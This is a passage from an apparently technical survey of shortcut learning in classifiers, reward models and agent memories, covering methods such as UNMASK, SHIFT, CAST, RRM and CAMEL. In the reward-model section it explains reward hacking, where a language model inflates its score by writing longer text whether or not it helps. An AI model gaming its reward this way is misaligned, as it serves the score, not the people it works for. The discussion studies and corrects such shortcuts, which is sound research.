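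The content of silence meets both conditions better, because the synthesiser itself produces the defects in the silence and Zhang and colleagues also saw them in a second dataset. This cue is still fragile, since a phone call or a noise filter could remove the defects.

Patient mix is harder to classify as a spurious correlation. The pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai is real, and a doctor there might use it, but it doesn't describe the lungs in a particular X-ray and doesn't apply in Indiana. A developer can train the network on balanced data and supply the local rate as a separate number. The hospital can then update that number when its patients change, which it can't easily do if the network has learned the rate from the images.

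When an artefact and the evidence share the same detail, the developer also has to decide how strongly to randomise. Liu and colleagues' control offers a way to set the limit. The developer can apply the processing to a dataset that lacks the artefact, increasing the strength until accuracy on that dataset starts to fall. For generated images, the paired and uncompressed collections could serve as that dataset.

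## Language models and reward models

Text classifiers also learn shortcuts, such as a stock phrase or a hospital's template for discharge notes. Models that compare two chatbot answers can rely on which is longer, has more formatting or comes first. Developers can correct or randomise these cues as they do with images, but an answer's style is often part of what makes it good.

Shortcuts are especially harmful in reward models. A reward model is a network that learns to score a language model's responses from people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

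In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out that if 80% of the preferred responses in the training data are longer than their rejected alternatives, a reward model can be 80% accurate just by counting tokens (words or parts of words). The language model can then raise its score by writing more, whether or not the extra text helps, which is called reward hacking.

Even mild selection can turn a rare cue into a common one. Suppose a reward model always scores responses that open with a certain phrase above those that don't, and a language model opens 5% of its responses with that phrase. If a developer generates eight responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, 34% of the kept responses will open with the phrase. With 64 responses per prompt, the share rises to 96%.

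### Proposing cues and checking them

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. Their main test was natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK works as follows:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
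2. The pipeline repairs faulty code and merges duplicates. This reduced 625 candidates to 172.
3. It tests whether each pattern goes with a label more often than chance would explain, then repeats the test on held-out examples. It keeps the ten best patterns.
4. It looks at examples where the cue contradicts the label, such as pairs that contain "never" but do not contradict each other. If the classifier answers "contradiction" more often on these than on examples without the cue, the pattern passes.
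5. One language model edits examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The pattern counts as a verified shortcut if its removal significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.
6. The code sorts the training data into groups with and without each verified cue, so that a developer can balance them or use another group-based correction.

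Step 5 is needed because examples with the cue might be harder for some other reason. All ten patterns passed step 4 for both classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, so only the edits in step 5 produced different results. Nine patterns passed step 5 for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label with the cue divided by the odds without it.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop in probability after removal | Verified for |
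|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implies | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

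Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not mean a model uses it. That is true in general, but this row is weak evidence. The drop of 7.4 points is about as large as the drops for cues that passed, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of the contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

The drops are also upper limits, because an edit often removes several overlapping cues at once. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

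The verified cues were useful for correction, but the best method depended on the task. HANS is a test set designed to catch models that rely on shared words. BERT's accuracy on it rose from 52.4% to 65.0% when BERT was trained alongside a small model given only the cues, with extra weight for rare combinations. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained only 4.1 points. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, did no better than ordinary training.

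DFR was the best method on a dataset of toxic online comments, raising BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. This is slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers reached with hand-labelled groups. The dataset's groups depend on which of eight identities a comment mentions. UNMASK found cues for six of the eight without seeing any identity labels, but missed "male" and "female".

UNMASK can find only cues that fit in a line of code. It would miss a shortcut based on topic or tone.

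### What preference data reward

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first three steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. In one of its six subsets, nine of the ten top features were non-lexical patterns, mostly length and formatting in the rejected responses. In the factuality subset, the main cue was Markdown headers. In another subset, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant, which could mean that the subset has no surface cues or that the code could not express them. The researchers did not test a reward model, so these results show only correlations in the data.

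A sparse autoencoder can find features that are hard to express as code. It is a network that rewrites a list of numbers h as a sum of a few learned directions,

ĥ = Σ_j z_j d_j,

where d_j is the direction for feature j and z_j is how active the feature is. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most of the activations at zero. A feature that is active on only a few inputs is often easy to name from those inputs.

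Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, apply this to seven preference datasets. They convert both responses in a pair into numerical representations, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on the differences. On average, four features are active for each pair. A language model names each feature from five pairs where the feature is strong, and another checks the name on up to 300 held-out pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

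| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

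The refusal result was a safety problem because users of LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbot answers, often chose the response that complied with a harmful request. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing gives 25%. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests.

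Most of the people who made the choices behind the sustainability result were politically centrist or left-leaning, so they probably did not object to sustainability itself. Movva and colleagues found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the prompt. A reward model could still learn to penalise it everywhere, including in answers to questions about the environment.

These features describe correlations and do not prove what influenced the voters. They also capture only about two thirds of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing, so they could miss some cues. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because the representations are unlikely to record whether an answer is right.

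*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead puts the autoencoder inside the reward model. GPT-4o names each feature from the texts that activate it, and the method sorts the features by whether they go with or against human preference. This is closer to auditing what a model has learned, whereas Movva and colleagues audit what a model could learn from the data.

### Switching off irrelevant features

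*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduces SHIFT, a method for switching off irrelevant features inside a classifier once a person can name them. SHIFT estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's performance, shows the important ones to a person, and sets to zero those that the person judges irrelevant. The developer can then train the edited classifier further.

The experiment used short professional biographies and a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so two of the four combinations of gender and profession were empty and reweighting was impossible. SHIFT needed neither new biographies nor gender labels. It found 67 important features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant after looking at texts from a general collection that activated them.

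The table gives accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from all four groups. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off, chosen by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
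| 55 features off, chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT performed nearly as well as training on balanced data. Selecting features by human judgement worked as well on average as selecting them with the gender labels, and better for the worst-performing group. The same procedure failed with ordinary neurons because the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

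This is only one task on a small model, with a familiar cue. A person can read 67 features, but a larger model may use far more. Training the autoencoders also takes a lot of compute, and any cue they do not capture stays in the model.

### Switching features off during training

The further training in SHIFT used the same biased biographies, but the classifier did not go back to relying on gender because the gender features were still turned off and it could not use them to reduce its error. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) builds on the same principle by removing unwanted concepts from a language model's internal activity during fine-tuning. This changes what the model learns without changing the data.

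Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, cite that work as an example of suppressing gender bias and apply a similar method, CAST, to hospital discharge notes. The task is to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The possible shortcuts include section headers, separators and repeated boilerplate. A language model labels each feature as relevant or as an artefact, and CAST subtracts every artefact feature while the later layers train:

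h′ = h − Σ_j z_j d_j,

where the sum covers only the artefact features. Suppose h = (3, 2) and an artefact feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 2. CAST subtracts (1.2, 1.6), which leaves (1.8, 0.4).

This changes h less than projecting out a concept direction, as P-ClArC does in image models. The full component of h along that direction is 3.4, but CAST removes only the 2 that the autoencoder attributes to the artefact. If the feature is inactive, CAST removes nothing. However, CAST also leaves in any part of the artefact that the autoencoder does not capture.

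Mu and Chen report that the method predicts better than ordinary fine-tuning of the same networks. They trained and tested on notes from the same collection, MIMIC-IV, so the results do not show whether the shortcuts are gone or how the method would perform at another hospital.

### Pairing responses across prompts

Liu and colleagues break the link between cues and preferences without naming any cue. Ordinary preference data contain only responses to the prompt in question, so a reward model can often pick the winner from length or formatting without considering the prompt. Their method, RRM, borrows responses from other prompts and labels the new pairs by two rules:

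- If one response was written for the prompt and the other was not, the first one wins.
- If neither was written for the prompt, the pair is a tie.

For a prompt that asks for a soup recipe, for example, a short recipe now beats a long, well-formatted essay on tax law, and two essays on tax law tie, whatever their formatting. Combining each original pair with two others yields eight new pairs in which a response to the prompt beats one borrowed from another prompt, and six in which two borrowed responses tie. Length does not predict the winner in the pairs that have one, because a borrowed response is as likely to be long as the response it competes against.

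Most of the new pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues ran their ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. Adding these pairs increased the training set from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The preferred response was the longer one in around 60% of the original pairs, but in the new set the preferred responses were slightly shorter on average, perhaps because the filter selected cases where the ordinary model had wrongly favoured the longer response.

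The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark that UNMASK examined.

| Subset | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

The language models that Liu and colleagues trained with RRM also improved. Their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, while their average response shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723. When they instead picked the best of 64 responses, the adjusted win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. Leaving out the ties made little difference.

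They also added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data as an artificial cue. They then added the phrase to some of the candidate responses and used each reward model to select the best one. RRM selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did.

Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the new pairs removes the influence of prompt-independent cues, but the guarantee seems weaker than that. The original pairs are still in the training set. A reward model could fit all the new pairs by preferring the on-topic response when only one is on topic, and still prefer the longer response when both are, which is the comparison that matters. The results suggest that the method reduces this kind of reliance in practice, but they don't rule it out.

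*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to write counterfactual responses, guided by a diagram of which attributes should and should not affect quality. Unlike borrowing responses, this can produce two on-topic responses that differ mainly in one attribute. However, the developer has to trust the language model's edits.

### Answer order and templates

Response order is the easiest text cue to randomise because swapping two responses changes neither of them. Liu and colleagues' reward model reads the prompt and both responses, then outputs "A" or "B". If the preferred response usually came first in training, the model could learn to output "A". Liu and colleagues therefore swap the responses at random, along with the label. They do not report how the model behaves without this step, so its benefit is unknown.

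A developer can measure the remaining position bias by running each comparison in both orders. If a response has an 80% chance of winning when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, position is affecting the result. Averaging the two gives 60%, though running both orders requires twice as many comparisons.

Templates are harder to randomise. A program can easily vary the instructions around a prompt, and a developer should draw them independently of the label, as with compression settings. But a hospital template also determines what doctors write down, so rewriting a note in another hospital's format would not add answers to the questions that the other hospital's doctors would have asked. CAST works on internal features instead. There seem to be no published measurements of how much randomising templates reduces a reward model's shortcuts.

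### When style is part of the answer

Text cues are hard to test in isolation, as two of UNMASK's results show. Unlike recompressing a slide, which leaves the tissue unchanged, halving the length of an answer nearly always changes its content.

UNMASK found that words such as "superb" and "stupid" predict the label in film reviews, but removing them through edits had almost no effect. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as correct, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. However, the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they may have replaced one word of praise with another. The classifier may therefore still rely on words of praise, even though the result shows that it does not depend on these particular words.

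For toxic comments, the same check classified insults such as "idiot" as a shortcut. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect of any cue. But an insult is often the reason a comment is toxic, so the edit may have removed real evidence of toxicity, and correcting for such a cue could make a classifier miss real abuse. With one correction method, BERT missed more toxic comments mentioning any of the eight identities when the correction used UNMASK's cues than when it used simpler word lists, although it wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones.

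Length causes a similar problem, because a longer answer may be padded or may contain a step that the reader needs. Liu and colleagues compared RRM with ODIN, a method that explicitly separates length from quality. ODIN produced shorter responses than RRM. Without any adjustment for length, it won 37.1% of the time against GPT-4, compared with 43.3% for RRM. ODIN may have removed useful detail, or the judge may have favoured longer answers.

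RRM handles length more sensibly than a fixed penalty because it can still reflect people's preference for a long answer when the prompt calls for one. But it treats anything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artefact, including some real qualities. If one borrowed response contains a false statement and the other is accurate, RRM labels them a tie. This might contribute to its loss of four points on reasoning, although Liu and colleagues suggest only that such artefacts affect mathematics and coding less.

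Whether a feature is spurious can also depend on the prompt. Refusing is right when a user asks for help with a crime, but not when they ask for a recipe. Removing refusals as a cue would damage a reward model, so the training data need examples of both appropriate and inappropriate refusals.

### Misleading memories in agents

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, and many agents store past experiences and retrieve them later. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies how spurious correlations get into these memories. An agent that relies on a spurious correlation may save the result as a new memory, which then makes the agent more likely to repeat the mistake.

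The study distinguishes three causes of spurious correlations. The first is a recorded common cause. For example, when a household task involves heating food, the agent retrieves memories that mention a microwave, and the right action is also to go to the microwave, so the agent may learn to go there whenever a memory mentions one. The second is an unrecorded common cause, such as a user's unstated preference. The third is selection. If the agent stores an entry only when certain conditions hold, unrelated facts can become correlated among the stored entries.

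The researchers built test cases for each cause from four existing datasets and combined four memory systems with three language models. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B on simulated household tasks. The last three columns give the rate of spurious reasoning for each cause.

| Memory system | Ordinary accuracy | Recorded cause | Unrecorded cause | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
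| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system improved ordinary accuracy and increased spurious reasoning. Some increase was inevitable because an agent without a memory can't retrieve a misleading one, so it is more useful to compare the memory systems with each other. AriGraph had both the highest accuracy and the most spurious reasoning, which fits the researchers' explanation that a system good at finding related memories also finds misleading ones. A-Mem is an exception, with the second-highest accuracy and the least spurious reasoning of the four.

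When the agent stores a memory, the proposed remedy, CAMEL, removes the part of its representation that comes from the shared context. When the agent searches its memories, CAMEL slightly changes the representations along directions that should not matter and demotes any memory whose ranking depends on them. The researchers report that CAMEL reduces spurious reasoning for all three causes without retraining the language model, and that ordinary performance stays the same or improves.

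Randomisation during agent training remains largely unexamined. No published test from 2026 appears to vary prompt templates or option order while an agent trains and then measure the agent's reliance on them. The household tasks would suit such a test, since a developer could move the microwave and change how the instructions describe it without changing the goal.
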